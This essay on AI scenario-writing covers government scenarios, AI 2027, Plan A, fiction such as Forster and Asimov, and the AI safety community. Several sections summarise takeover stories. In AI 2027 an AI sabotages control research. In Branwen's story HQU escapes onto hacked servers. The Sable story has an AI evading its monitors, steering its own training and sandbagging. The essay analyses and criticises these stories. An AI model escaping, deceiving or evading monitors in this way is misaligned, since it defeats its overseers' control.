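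The stories deliberately leave out any action by the UK government, so that a department can add its own policy to each future and see what changes. They generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use of AI. A department worried about very capable systems that laws or costs keep out of use would have to write that future itself.

The officials found that AI would become more capable even if progress slowed, and that it could bring large gains in productivity, public services and science. Without government intervention, it could also cause serious and potentially existential harm. They expected a few large companies to keep dominating frontier AI and the US and China to keep competing, and they warned that AI could displace many cognitive workers.

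Some of these findings are forecasts, although the officials did not set out to assess how likely each scenario is. If a few companies will probably dominate the frontier, Open Frontier is less likely than a reader would assume from its equal place in the table. The Centre for Future Generations also declined to give likelihoods, yet one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Both organisations consulted experts and studied trends, so these judgements may be well founded, but they do not follow from writing five scenarios.

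Leaving out likelihoods discourages readers from planning only for the most likely scenario, but a planner still needs them when no policy is best in every scenario. Suppose that Slow Burn and Take-Off are the only possible futures, and that policy A is worth 9 points in Slow Burn and 1 in Take-Off, while policy B is worth 6 and 5. If the probability of Take-Off is p, A is worth 9 − 8p on average and B is worth 6 − p, so B is better on average only if p is above 3/7, or about 43%. Someone who thinks p is 10% and still chooses B gives up 2.3 points on average in exchange for a better worst case. That may be wise, but they cannot know how much they are giving up without estimating p.

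### RCP8.5

If planners give no likelihoods, readers may supply their own. A well-documented case is RCP8.5, one of four pathways that climate modellers used for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's assessment of 2013 and 2014. Its name refers to 8.5 watts of additional heating per square metre by 2100, the most of the four. The modellers wanted a wide range of outcomes and did not offer any pathway as a forecast.

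RCP8.5 assumed no policies to limit climate change, and many researchers and journalists presented it as "business as usual", the future to expect if nothing changed. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020) that the pathway was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future and required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. A world without climate policy need not burn that much coal, since other energy sources may become cheaper.

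Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy defended RCP8.5 against criticism in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020). They wrote that total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of the pathway, and that it remained useful for studying risks up to the middle of the century. This is a reasonable defence of using it for the next few decades, but much weaker support for its coal-heavy world of 2100, because the four pathways had barely separated by 2020.

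A study of flood damage under RCP8.5 can be a good answer to a "what if" question, but reporting the damage as what will happen by default is misleading. Quoting Take-Off as the British government's forecast would be the same mistake.

### Scenario forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast written as a story, and its stated goal is predictive accuracy. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating all its coding in early 2027. China steals its best model, and superintelligence follows within about a year. Staff then find signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, they carry on, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, they switch to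 a safer way of building AI and keep control.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time. Its authors began with the months up to mid-2025, worked out what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that draft and started again. They were not aiming for a particular outcome, and they finished the race ending before they began the other. They also drew on about 25 tabletop role-play exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

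In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland gives two main reasons for writing a second ending. The team wanted to show what success might look like and which decisions would lead to it, and they worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were. They considered the race ending more likely. They also tried to write a slowdown in which people had enough time to solve the problem properly, instead of two or three months, but could not find a believable political route to it. In the published version, humanity is lucky several times. The failed attempt reflects the team's view of politics, and another team might have found a route they missed.

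A scenario that follows one path out of many makes different kinds of claims in its broad outline and in its details. Lifland explains that the team tried to choose the most likely answers to the big questions, such as when AI would overtake people, whether its goals would conflict with theirs, and how far governments would get involved. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. For example, they had to give the AI a specific goal, and Lifland recalls thinking that their choice had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. Evidence that AI progress will be far slower would therefore refute the forecast, but evidence against that specific goal would not.

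Choosing the most likely event for each month would not have produced the most likely story. Lifland imagines an extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. A writer who always picks the likelier option would leave it out every time, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%. With ten unrelated events of this kind, a realistic two-year story should include about seven surprises, but the month-by-month method would include none. Lifland thinks *AI 2027* probably has too few surprises, but adding one invites the complaint that this exact event is very unlikely.

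The story in *AI 2027* is only partly based on the numerical forecasts published with it. The team finished the estimates of computing power early and copied them into the story. They completed the forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive, and how quickly it would then improve, after much of the story was written. Moving events to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team made few changes, and those forecasts mainly explain their reasoning. Kokotajlo's own estimate moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication, but the story kept its date.

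### The most likely year and the median year

The title of *AI 2027* refers to the authors' modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the work of top human experts. The modal year is the single most likely one. The median is the date by which they think there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. The two can be far apart if the possible dates stretch a long way into the future, as in this invented forecast:

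| Year | Chance that AGI arrives that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| 2027 | 20% | 35% |
| 2028 | 14% | 49% |
| 2029 | 10% | 59% |
| Later or never | 41%, spread over many years | – |

This forecaster thinks AGI is most likely to arrive in 2027, but gives that year only a 20% chance. The median of the forecast is 2029.

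The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published in January 2026, reports that Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when they published *AI 2027*. By January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and to 2035. *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other newspapers compared 2027, the old modal year, with newer figures based on medians. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's 2035 gives a delay of eight years, although his median had moved by only four.

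Some of the articles also wrongly implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. But the authors admit that they had not reported their old medians prominently, and the year in the title made the misreading understandable. In November 2025 they added a note to the scenario to explain the difference. They later estimated in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70–90% as fast as in the story.

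### Normative scenarios

A normative scenario describes a future that its authors recommend and the steps that would lead to it. Normative and exploratory scenarios can overlap. For example, the Foresight Institute's AI Pathways project describes two plausible futures to show where different choices could lead, without recommending either.

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is prescriptive. The project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

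Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing to Plan A, explains its main rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The authors stipulate that America makes only good choices. Other actors have to behave believably, and they try to thwart America whenever they have a reason to. The authors therefore had to explain why China would sign an agreement. Their answer is that China shares American fears about AI and is also behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

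Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to cheat. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres, and by the scenario's estimate they could find 98.5% of them. They then move the chips they find to data centres that both sides can inspect.

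Plan A sets the length of the delay by weighing the dangers of speed against those of slowness. Developing AI too fast leaves no time to make it safe, but if development is too slow, the treaty may collapse, as several arms control agreements have. A country that had hidden the missing 1.5% of chips might also use them to build a dangerous AI, which Plan A estimates would take more than ten years. Eventually, better chips and methods would let a small laboratory do the same. So in the scenario, the two countries let AI advance to the level of the best human experts by the mid-2030s and pause there. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

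Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's individual authors give it a 3–15% chance of happening. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years, even after both countries had signed it. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year, and an agreement that had to last twenty years would have a 73% chance of failing. This supports the authors' argument against a much longer delay. According to a summary by the company TIMEWELL, they consider an all-out race the most likely path, at 25–50%.

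### Testing a policy by writing it out

Plan A is written as a story partly to find its weak points. Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo had proposed this use of scenarios in October 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The writer takes a policy, tries to write a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and keeps asking what happens next. Unlike exploratory planning, which compares many futures, this method concentrates on one plan.

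One of their examples is retraining. In the past, workers displaced by machines moved into new jobs, so a government might propose courses for people whose jobs AI takes over. Someone writing this out as a scenario has to name the new jobs. If AI can do all office work, people may move into manual work, and the writer must then ask how long automated researchers will take to develop robots that can do that too. The proposal may still be useful for a while, but the comparison with earlier technologies no longer supports it.

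Another test is whether every actor in the story is acting in its own best interest, given what the others are doing. If a country keeps to a treaty when it would gain by cheating, the writer has probably assumed the problem away. One reader objected that real leaders often act from ego or whim. Turner and Kokotajlo allow for ignorance and coordination failures, but want the writer to explain whenever an actor passes up an advantage.

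Writing Plan A exposed a gap of this kind. Its writers wanted the US and China to agree to a pause, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not yet exist. They added an urgent programme earlier in the story to develop it, and also changed their present-day policy priorities. A list of recommendations could have included both the pause and the inspections without anyone noticing that this technology was missing.

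Turner and Kokotajlo compare the exercise to asking a builder for blueprints, which should be necessary but not sufficient to win the contract. They also warn that a detailed story can make its writers overconfident, and that a policy should work in many other plausible worlds, as in the sixth step of exploratory planning.

Friedman's main objection is that no one can test a policy by assuming the political change it depends on. The assumption is still useful, because a plan that failed even with a wise American government would not be worth pursuing. But it removes the part of the test that Plan A seems most likely to fail. For example, a commenter on the announcement suggested that a frightened American government might simply take over the AI companies, and could not find that possibility in the scenario. The "what if?" questions that Turner and Kokotajlo recommend could extend the test.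 Another version of Plan A could, for instance, have one president sign the agreement and the next abandon it.

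## What can novels, films and short stories contribute?

Novelists and film-makers imagine the future without trying to test a policy or defend a forecast. Some philosophers still think readers can learn from fiction in much the same way as scientists learn from experiments.

### Stories as extended thought experiments

The philosopher Catherine Elgin uses the idea of exemplification to explain what fiction can contribute. An object exemplifies a feature if it both has the feature and refers to it. Every painting contains viscous paint, but most don't draw attention to it. Jackson Pollock's *Number One* exemplifies viscosity because its clots, dribbles and spatters do. Elgin regards a work of fiction as an extended thought experiment, in which the author chooses characters and circumstances that isolate some feature of life and make it easy to notice.

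In E. M. Forster's short story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food, music and conversation. Over time, odd noises spoil the music, the bathwater starts to smell, and the artificial fruit goes mouldy. People complain to a committee, then get used to each fault. No one understands the whole Machine any more, so when the apparatus that mends it breaks down, no one can repair it, and the people who depend on it die.

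The story has no villain, and the Machine never turns against anyone. This lets Forster examine dependence without hostility, whereas most AI fiction mixes the two. He shows how a society could lose control through small adjustments, each easier than protesting. The story isn't evidence that a real society would do so, because Forster stipulates that no one kept the skills to repair the Machine. Another writer could give the same Machine well-trained repair crews and have everyone survive.

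A one-sentence version of Forster's plot would leave out the gradual adjustment, which is the most informative part. According to *The Epistemic Value of Speculative Fiction* (2015), longer and more emotional stories with seemingly irrelevant details help readers appraise the consequences of a philosophical idea better than thought experiments do. But these details also make a story harder to test by changing one feature at a time, because readers can rarely tell which ones the outcome depends on.

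Isaac Asimov made this kind of test easier by keeping a set of rules fixed and varying the circumstances from story to story. His First Law forbids a robot to injure a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless this conflicts with the First, and the Third requires it to protect itself unless this conflicts with the First or Second.

In *Runaround* (1942), two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. They give the order casually, so the Second Law, which requires robots to obey humans, affects Speedy only weakly. Speedy is expensive, so its makers have strengthened the Third Law, which requires robots to protect themselves. Because there is danger near the selenium, the two laws balance at a certain distance from it, and Speedy runs in circles. This continues until one of the men puts himself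 in danger and the First Law, which requires robots to protect humans, overrides the other two.

Isaac Asimov's short story "Runaround" gives a counterexample that is useful even though it is invented. It shows that rules which look safe as a ranked list can fail if each rule also has a strength that varies with the situation. Whether real machines would fail in this way depends on whether anyone builds them to weigh rules as Speedy, the robot in the story, does.

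The video game *Universal Paperclips* (2017) casts the player as the AI. In Avin's description, it lets players experience the thought experiment behind the orthogonality thesis. The player starts by clicking a button to make one paperclip, and later earns people's trust by curing cancer and bringing about world peace. With enough trust, the player can release hypnotic drones that end human control, and then turn the Earth and eventually the universe into paperclips. Players can see from their own behaviour how pursuing a harmless goal creates a demand for resources. However, the game's rules guarantee that the takeover is possible, which is one of the premises that Bostrom's story leaves unsupported.

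### What distorts AI fiction

Avin thinks that fiction can broaden people's horizons, but describes four pressures that make it a poor guide to the future. The most obvious is the need to entertain. Writers have to earn a living and Hollywood films have to recover large budgets, so the plot needs a contest that an audience can enjoy. In the *Terminator* films, Skynet can send killers through time but cannot defeat a human resistance army, because a quick victory would end the story too early.

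Storytellers are also under pressure to give AI a visible body. Skynet is a computer network, which is hard to film, so audiences mostly remember a metal skeleton with red eyes. A program that sets prices or ranks job applicants is also hard to portray, because an actor can't play it. Avin worries that bodies like Skynet's skeleton distract people from algorithms, networks and swarms.

The stories that people write lack diversity, and so do the ones that become popular. Far more people know *Terminator* than Janelle Monáe's *Metropolis* recordings, which follow an android on the run after falling in love with a human and use androids to represent people whom society treats as inferior. Avin admits that his own examples have the same problem. Seven of the eight are British or American, and the other is a German silent film.

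Finally, writers have limited accountability for their predictions, because audiences and critics judge them on the quality of the story. *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) put a talking, scheming computer on a mission to Jupiter in 2001, and the film's reputation did not suffer when this didn't happen. Avin adds that misleading fiction may do limited harm, since experts who try to predict the future of AI also do badly.

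### Generalising from fictional evidence

Correcting for these pressures would not turn a story into evidence, as Yudkowsky argued in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that when someone mentioned building a very smart AI, people would ask whether that had led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. They did not believe the film was true, but they treated it as a historical case. A scriptwriter chose the war, so the film is not a sample of how building such an AI turns out.

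Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake. Someone had cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as a sign that linking brains to computers would not make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional person's medical history. He allows that a writer's choices can be slight evidence. If Vinge knew a lot about computers, he might have depicted the technology as weak because he thought it was, though he might also have done so to suit the plot.

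The essay also argues that stories leave no room for uncertainty. A forecaster can assign probabilities to several outcomes, but a novelist has to choose one. Referring to the story by its title then makes its many separate assumptions sound like a single possibility. Suppose a story depends on 20 yes-or-no choices. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to make them. If all are equally likely at first, it takes 18 bits of evidence, each of which halves the number of possibilities, to get down to four, and only two more to settle on one. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* is treating it as one of a few candidates without first gathering those 18 bits of evidence.

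A defender of fiction can accept all of this and still use stories as a source of hypotheses. Forster's story suggests that people who depend on a system stop learning how to repair it. Anyone can then look for evidence of this outside the story, for example among pilots who rely on autopilots. The fallacy is to accept the claim without looking for such evidence.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because stories also affect which hypotheses people think of. *The Matrix* leads them to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and Yudkowsky thinks the worst damage is that borrowed stories stop people from using their own imagination. Since Avin's four pressures affect nearly every popular film about AI, someone who collects hypotheses only from films will keep finding robots with bodies and humans who fight back. Psychologists can separately measure whether such stories also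 change opinions.

### Takeover stories by people who worry about AI

Some writers on AI risk have put real technical detail into fiction. Gwern Branwen's *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* (2022) is meant to show a sudden takeover using only known kinds of neural networks. A researcher starts an automated search for better AI designs and goes out for the night. The search produces a system called HQU, which trains on games, programming, web browsing and text prediction. Overnight, HQU develops a concept of itself and reads an old web page about Clippy, an evil AI that makes paperclips. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at perhaps 0.001%, but Clippy's reward for taking over the world would be so large that HQU starts to act as Clippy would.

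Branwen describes in detail how HQU escapes and grows. HQU breaks into a badly written website, copies itself to a rented server, counterfeits a cryptocurrency to buy computing power, and uses a flaw in the Linux operating system to infect a billion devices. Branwen also estimates how much computing power HQU gains. Its first run used 4,096 specialised chips for a day, each as powerful as at least eight ordinary devices, or about 33,000 device-days. Half a billion infected devices working for a week provide 3.5 billion device-days, roughly 100,000 times as much.

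The story is much vaguer about how the AI becomes so capable. Branwen explains HQU's first leap with a list of guesses that begin with "perhaps", such as a single helpful line of code or a hardware fault. Later the AI has to train a far larger successor on devices whose internet connections are too slow for the job. It invents a better training method, which Branwen does not describe, so that decades of training take days. Nanomachines get one paragraph, and the last three headings, "1 Year", "1 Decade" and "1 Century", have no text under them.

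Branwen linked many of the technical claims in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* to research papers. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter who already knew many of the papers still could not work out how HQU was built. Another called the links a Gish gallop, the debating trick of burying an opponent in weak arguments. Others thought this unfair because the links support successive steps of one argument. But even if every link is accurate, papers on the individual steps do not show that the steps would work in sequence.

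Yudkowsky and Nate Soares included a longer story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic runs its new AI, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to solve mathematical problems. Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. AI in Context, a video project of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation that Sable has over a trillion thoughts during the run. If each thought were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think them all.

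The book explains Sable's escape from supervision in some detail. Its way of thinking changes until Galvanic's monitors, which were trained on earlier models, no longer detect its dangerous thoughts. Sable also knows that Galvanic will train it further on the thoughts that lead to correct answers, so it repeats the thoughts it wants to keep while solving problems. The company then unknowingly builds them into every later copy. Sable holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to avoid attention.

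According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the copies then steal Sable's files, raise money and design a virus that causes cancer. Survivors hand over more and more work to AI and robots. Three years after the first run, Sable understands its own mind well enough to improve it without changing its goals, and after about a week of experiments it has molecular factories. The reader learns what these breakthroughs make possible, but not how Sable achieves them.

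In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, objects to an earlier step in the story. Sable becomes much more intelligent by running on more chips, using a new technique that the book calls parallel scaling. Alexander thinks this is an unjustified assumption that decides the main disagreement in advance. Parallel scaling allows one AI to become dangerous in a single night, whereas many people who worry about AI expect competing systems to improve over several years, which would give companies some chance to catch the early signs of danger.

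One way to test this objection is to remove the technique and see whether the story still works. AI in Context did something close to this in a video retelling, in which Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own settings. The makers concluded that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough. The video shows that the plot doesn't need parallel scaling, but its makers were free to decide that the AI would succeed.

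Yudkowsky and Soares openly say that they wrote some of the plot of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for its effect on readers. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they found an immediate leap to superintelligence entirely plausible but thought it would feel less so in fiction. According to *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, they made Galvanic fairly careful because readers might otherwise have blamed the disaster on a cynical view of AI companies. Choices like these are sensible for a storyteller, and they are why Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against treating stories as evidence.

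In keeping with that warning, the book presents only the ending as a prediction. It compares humanity to a person playing chess against the program Stockfish, who can't predict the program's moves but can predict losing. The player can do so because Stockfish has a long record of beating people under fixed rules. Sable has no such record, so the reader has to rely on the arguments in the rest of the book.

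### Testing an AI model on science fiction

Fiction can also provide test questions for real systems. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to list works in which an AI or robot makes an ethical decision, and to recall the important moments in each. The model then wrote a question about each moment, with the character's actual choice and some alternatives as answers. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers from 824 works, a few of them non-fiction.

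They also had a language model label the reasons for bad decisions in 13,058 moments from 783 works. These were the most common:

| Reason for the bad decision | Share |
|---|---|
| Misinterpreting instructions | 14.8% |
| Utilitarian calculation | 14.6% |
| Conflicting goals | 11.9% |
| Questionable assessment of risk | 11.3% |
| Wrong conclusion | 5.9% |
| Self-preservation | 5.1% |

The test of a real model was much smaller, with 51 questions from six works, including *Runaround*, *The Terminator* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Three people judged whether each possible answer was desirable, and the main results cover the 189 answers on which they all agreed. The fictional machines' choices matched the human judgements 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024, matched them 79.4% of the time, and 95.8% with the best sets of written rules, which included a version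 of Asimov's Three Laws that a language model had revised once.

Sermanet and colleagues conclude that misinterpreting instructions, the most common failure in fiction, is not how modern AI behaves. They propose a "Paperclip Paradox", in which an AI that makes such trivial mistakes may be powerful in a narrow field but probably not in general. They also think their results challenge the orthogonality thesis.

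The results are good evidence that the model could recognise what people wanted in familiar stories. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser can recognise this too, but does not care about it. The model only had to label answers, and never had to give up a goal of its own to do the right thing. Another part of the experiment gives the orthogonality thesis a little support. When the researchers told the model to swap good and bad, its agreement with people fell to 23.3%, although it was just as capable as before. Under the same instruction, agreement reached only 45% with the revised Three Laws, but 92.3% with a set of 128 rules generated from science fiction and repeatedly revised.

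### Experiments in simulated futures

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose placing volunteers in a simulated future, varying one feature of it at random, and measuring what they do. The simulation might be a written description, a mock app, virtual reality or a staged environment. In one earlier study, volunteers took orders from a humanoid robot boss whose replies the experimenters secretly controlled.

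"The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" used short written cases to study what people want from driverless cars. As citizens, people wanted the cars to save as many lives as possible, but as customers they preferred cars that protected their passengers. The Moral Machine experiment later showed pictures of unavoidable crashes to people around the world and collected over 40 million decisions about whom to spare. A novelist could have imagined the conflict between citizens and customers, but could not have measured how common it was.

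These experiments can still go wrong if volunteers don't behave like future users, the technology turns out differently, or society changes before it arrives. About 20 years ago, for example, researchers asked the public about using nanotechnology to improve people's mental abilities, but the technology did not develop in that direction.

Rahwan and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study technologies that already exist, at least as small prototypes, and effects that appear quickly. They recommend dividing AI into narrow applications, such as self-driving cars or medical triage, and think scenarios in which AI changes civilisation are hard to test. An experimenter could let volunteers rely on an AI assistant for an afternoon, then take it away and see how well they cope, but Forster's story depends on what happens after several generations.

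## Who uses these methods, and how has the balance between them changed?

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a half-joking warning that people were becoming servants of their machines. His letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, 46 years before Forster's *The Machine Stops*. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was evolving much faster than animals. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and that the machines would treat them kindly because they would still need people for repairs. He gave no date for this, but called for the destruction of every machine. He took any objection that this was impossible as proof that people were already enslaved, so nothing could have shown that he was wrong.

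### From fables to thought experiments

By 1960 some machines could learn, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener thought people had dismissed Butler too easily. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) described a draughts program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He explained the danger with stories about magic that follows instructions literally. In one, *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

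Wiener also invented a modern case. The owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, and unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener's explanation, which doesn't depend on magic, is that a machine may act faster than people can understand what it is doing, so they may not know to switch it off until it is too late.

The next two well-known warnings came from essays about machines that improve themselves. In 1965 Jack Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, described how an "ultraintelligent" machine could design better machines and start an intelligence explosion. In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, wrote about the resulting break in history, the technological singularity. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) says that the computing pioneer John von Neumann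 had considered runaway AI in the 1940s and rejected the idea.

From about 2003 to 2014, the best-known cases came from philosophy. Bostrom published the paperclip maximiser in 2003, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and published the treacherous turn in 2014. The paperclip maximiser resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but Bostrom removed the limit set by the owner's bank balance and made the machine intelligent enough to resist being switched off. His version covers far more possible goals and machines, but it is harder to compare with anything real, because a factory owner can run out of money and a superintelligence has no such obvious limit. This abstraction suited philosophers, who wanted to test general claims and had no advanced AI system to describe.

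### The request for dated stories

Daniel Kokotajlo, later lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* while working at AI Impacts, a small think tank that studies the future of AI. Kokotajlo (2020) observed that people usually imagined advanced AI arriving in a world much like the present. One remedy was to reason so generally that unforeseen changes would not matter. Kokotajlo instead tried listing particular changes and checking the reasoning against them.

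In June 2021 he and Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran a two-day online workshop for writing vignettes, which are short, plausible histories of the future. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, the announcement, said that participants needed no literary talent. They would read one another's stories, criticise the implausible parts and revise. A critic might ask, for example, whether the US government would really do nothing at that point in the story, or how twenty nations came to agree not to build a certain kind of AI.

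The participants interpreted the task in different ways. Kokotajlo later told the journalist Jasmine Sun, in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction*, that some wrote timelines with dates while others wrote ordinary fiction, such as a day in the life of a woman in 2035 who talks to her AI husband.

The first aim listed in AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (October 2021) was to check that abstract views about AI had plausible concrete versions, including proposals for a safe future as well as stories of extinction. Writers were to keep revising until objections about realism died down. A story could therefore pass because it was realistic or because its critics shared the writer's assumptions.

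The most influential vignette was Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021). He wrote it one forecast year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, much as his team later wrote *AI 2027*. Its partial success established his reputation as a forecaster. He later estimated that it took him two months of half-time work. *AI 2027* took about five people more than half a year.

Other organisations had begun to use stories by then. *TASRA* (2023) classifies large-scale risks from AI by who is responsible and whether they acted deliberately, and illustrates each type with a story. British officials wrote their first set of AI scenarios in the same year. *AI 2027* and the Centre for Future Generations' five scenarios followed in 2025, then Plan A and an update to the British scenarios in 2026.

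The older methods remain in use. Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book argues from general principles and adds a story, and people still cite the paperclip maximiser. But someone who wants to influence AI policy can now be expected to give dates, name the actors and explain what each does next.

### Why did the change happen?

Real language models, demands for specifics and a wider audience could each explain the move towards scenarios. Writing from the time is better evidence of the reasons than people's memories. In 2025, when Sun asked him about the workshop, Kokotajlo first dated it to 2019, then corrected himself and said his memory was rusty.

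Language models gave writers a real technology to describe instead of an abstract agent with a goal. But Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* appeared more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander recalls in *Introducing AI 2027* that models at the time could write a paragraph-length story from a prompt and, with great effort, get more than half of single-digit additions right. Kokotajlo did not list progress in language models among his reasons for writing the vignette, but the models did shape what he wrote. He considered how companies would respond when users asked chatbots about their feelings, and guessed that companies would train the chatbots to give dull answers and that users would then demand more personality.

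These models are probably a better explanation for what happened after 2022. Millions of people could then try a chatbot, and the British government had a reason to commission scenarios about AI. Rapid progress also made it more practical to write stories that give dates for events. A writer who expects superintelligence in five years can describe each year, while one who expects it in eighty would have to invent several generations of politics.

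The demand for specifics fits the events of 2021 much better, although it came from people who already worried about AI. *What 2026 looks like* quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who wanted someone to write down the state of the world, including its GDP, for every year until an intelligence explosion. He could not write even one plausible version himself, except an absurdly fast one. Kokotajlo also mentioned the "tales of doom" by Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. Readers had found them helpful, but they contained no dates or numbers. These people wanted to find out whether their own beliefs made sense when written out in full.

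In 2021, Kokotajlo wanted a collection of vignettes for strategy discussions at the Center on Long-Term Risk, the research group where he then worked, so the aim of reaching a wider audience explains little about that work. It explains much more about how *AI 2027* was presented. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, the team hired web designers, and the reviewers included congressional staff and people from Washington think tanks. Kokotajlo told Sun that the people of the world needed to know where AI was heading. Alexander hoped the story would at least get people "talking specifics about why they disagree".

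Researchers therefore seem to have adopted stories with dated events to test their own thinking, and only later found them useful for persuading others. But a story revised for a large audience may persuade people for reasons unrelated to how well it held up when researchers used it to test their thinking.

### A community that checks its own work

Some sociologists focus on the people who write and judge the stories. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe these people as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Many belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, or hold the related view that the far future matters enormously.

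Ahmed and her colleagues examine four activities that sustain the community: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joins a forum, takes a job at an AI company to reduce the risk, and then notices the forum's ideas spreading through industry and government.

Money helps these ideas spread. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed told Hendrix (2024) that the study began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried was funding the field. Some computer science professors used his foundation's grants to buy a term off from teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. Bankman-Fried's company soon collapsed and he went to prison for fraud, but the community kept growing. Ahmed also reported that people on its forums sometimes advised one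 another not to mention a project's links to effective altruism.

The vignettes workshop fits this description well. It met in an online space run by the forum LessWrong, with support from the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Kokotajlo published his story on LessWrong. If everyone at such a workshop believes that AI will rapidly improve itself, no one is likely to criticise a story for assuming it. Agreement among ten of these writers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the same view separately. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field escaped some of academia's burdens by building its own institutions, but may also have lost some of academia's strengths.

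Physicists and biologists also form epistemic communities, with their own journals, funders and habits, as a defender could point out. But physicists regularly find out from experiments that they are wrong, while readers must wait years to check a story about 2035. Until then, the best safeguard is criticism from people who do not share the writer's assumptions.

The *AI 2027* team sought such criticism by asking for comments on their drafts and holding a contest for rival scenarios. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo thought most of the entries were poor. He marked one down as implausible because in it a speech by the Pope led to global governance. He may have been right, but a contest cannot do much to broaden a community's views if that community decides what is plausible.

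### What 81 papers left out

Peer review should provide some of this outside criticism. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) examined papers that had passed it. In September 2024, the three researchers searched two large academic databases and found 233 entries on AI and existential risk. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not focus on the subject, 81 remained, and at least two of the researchers read each one.

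They found bold claims with little support. Many papers defined AI by comparison with humans, and a considerable proportion assumed that it would become conscious or self-aware, often without explaining how. Many also calculated when a catastrophe would happen or how likely it was. Almost none discussed the chips, money, companies or political conditions that advanced AI would require. One exception was a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and resource shortages would slow any runaway growth in intelligence.

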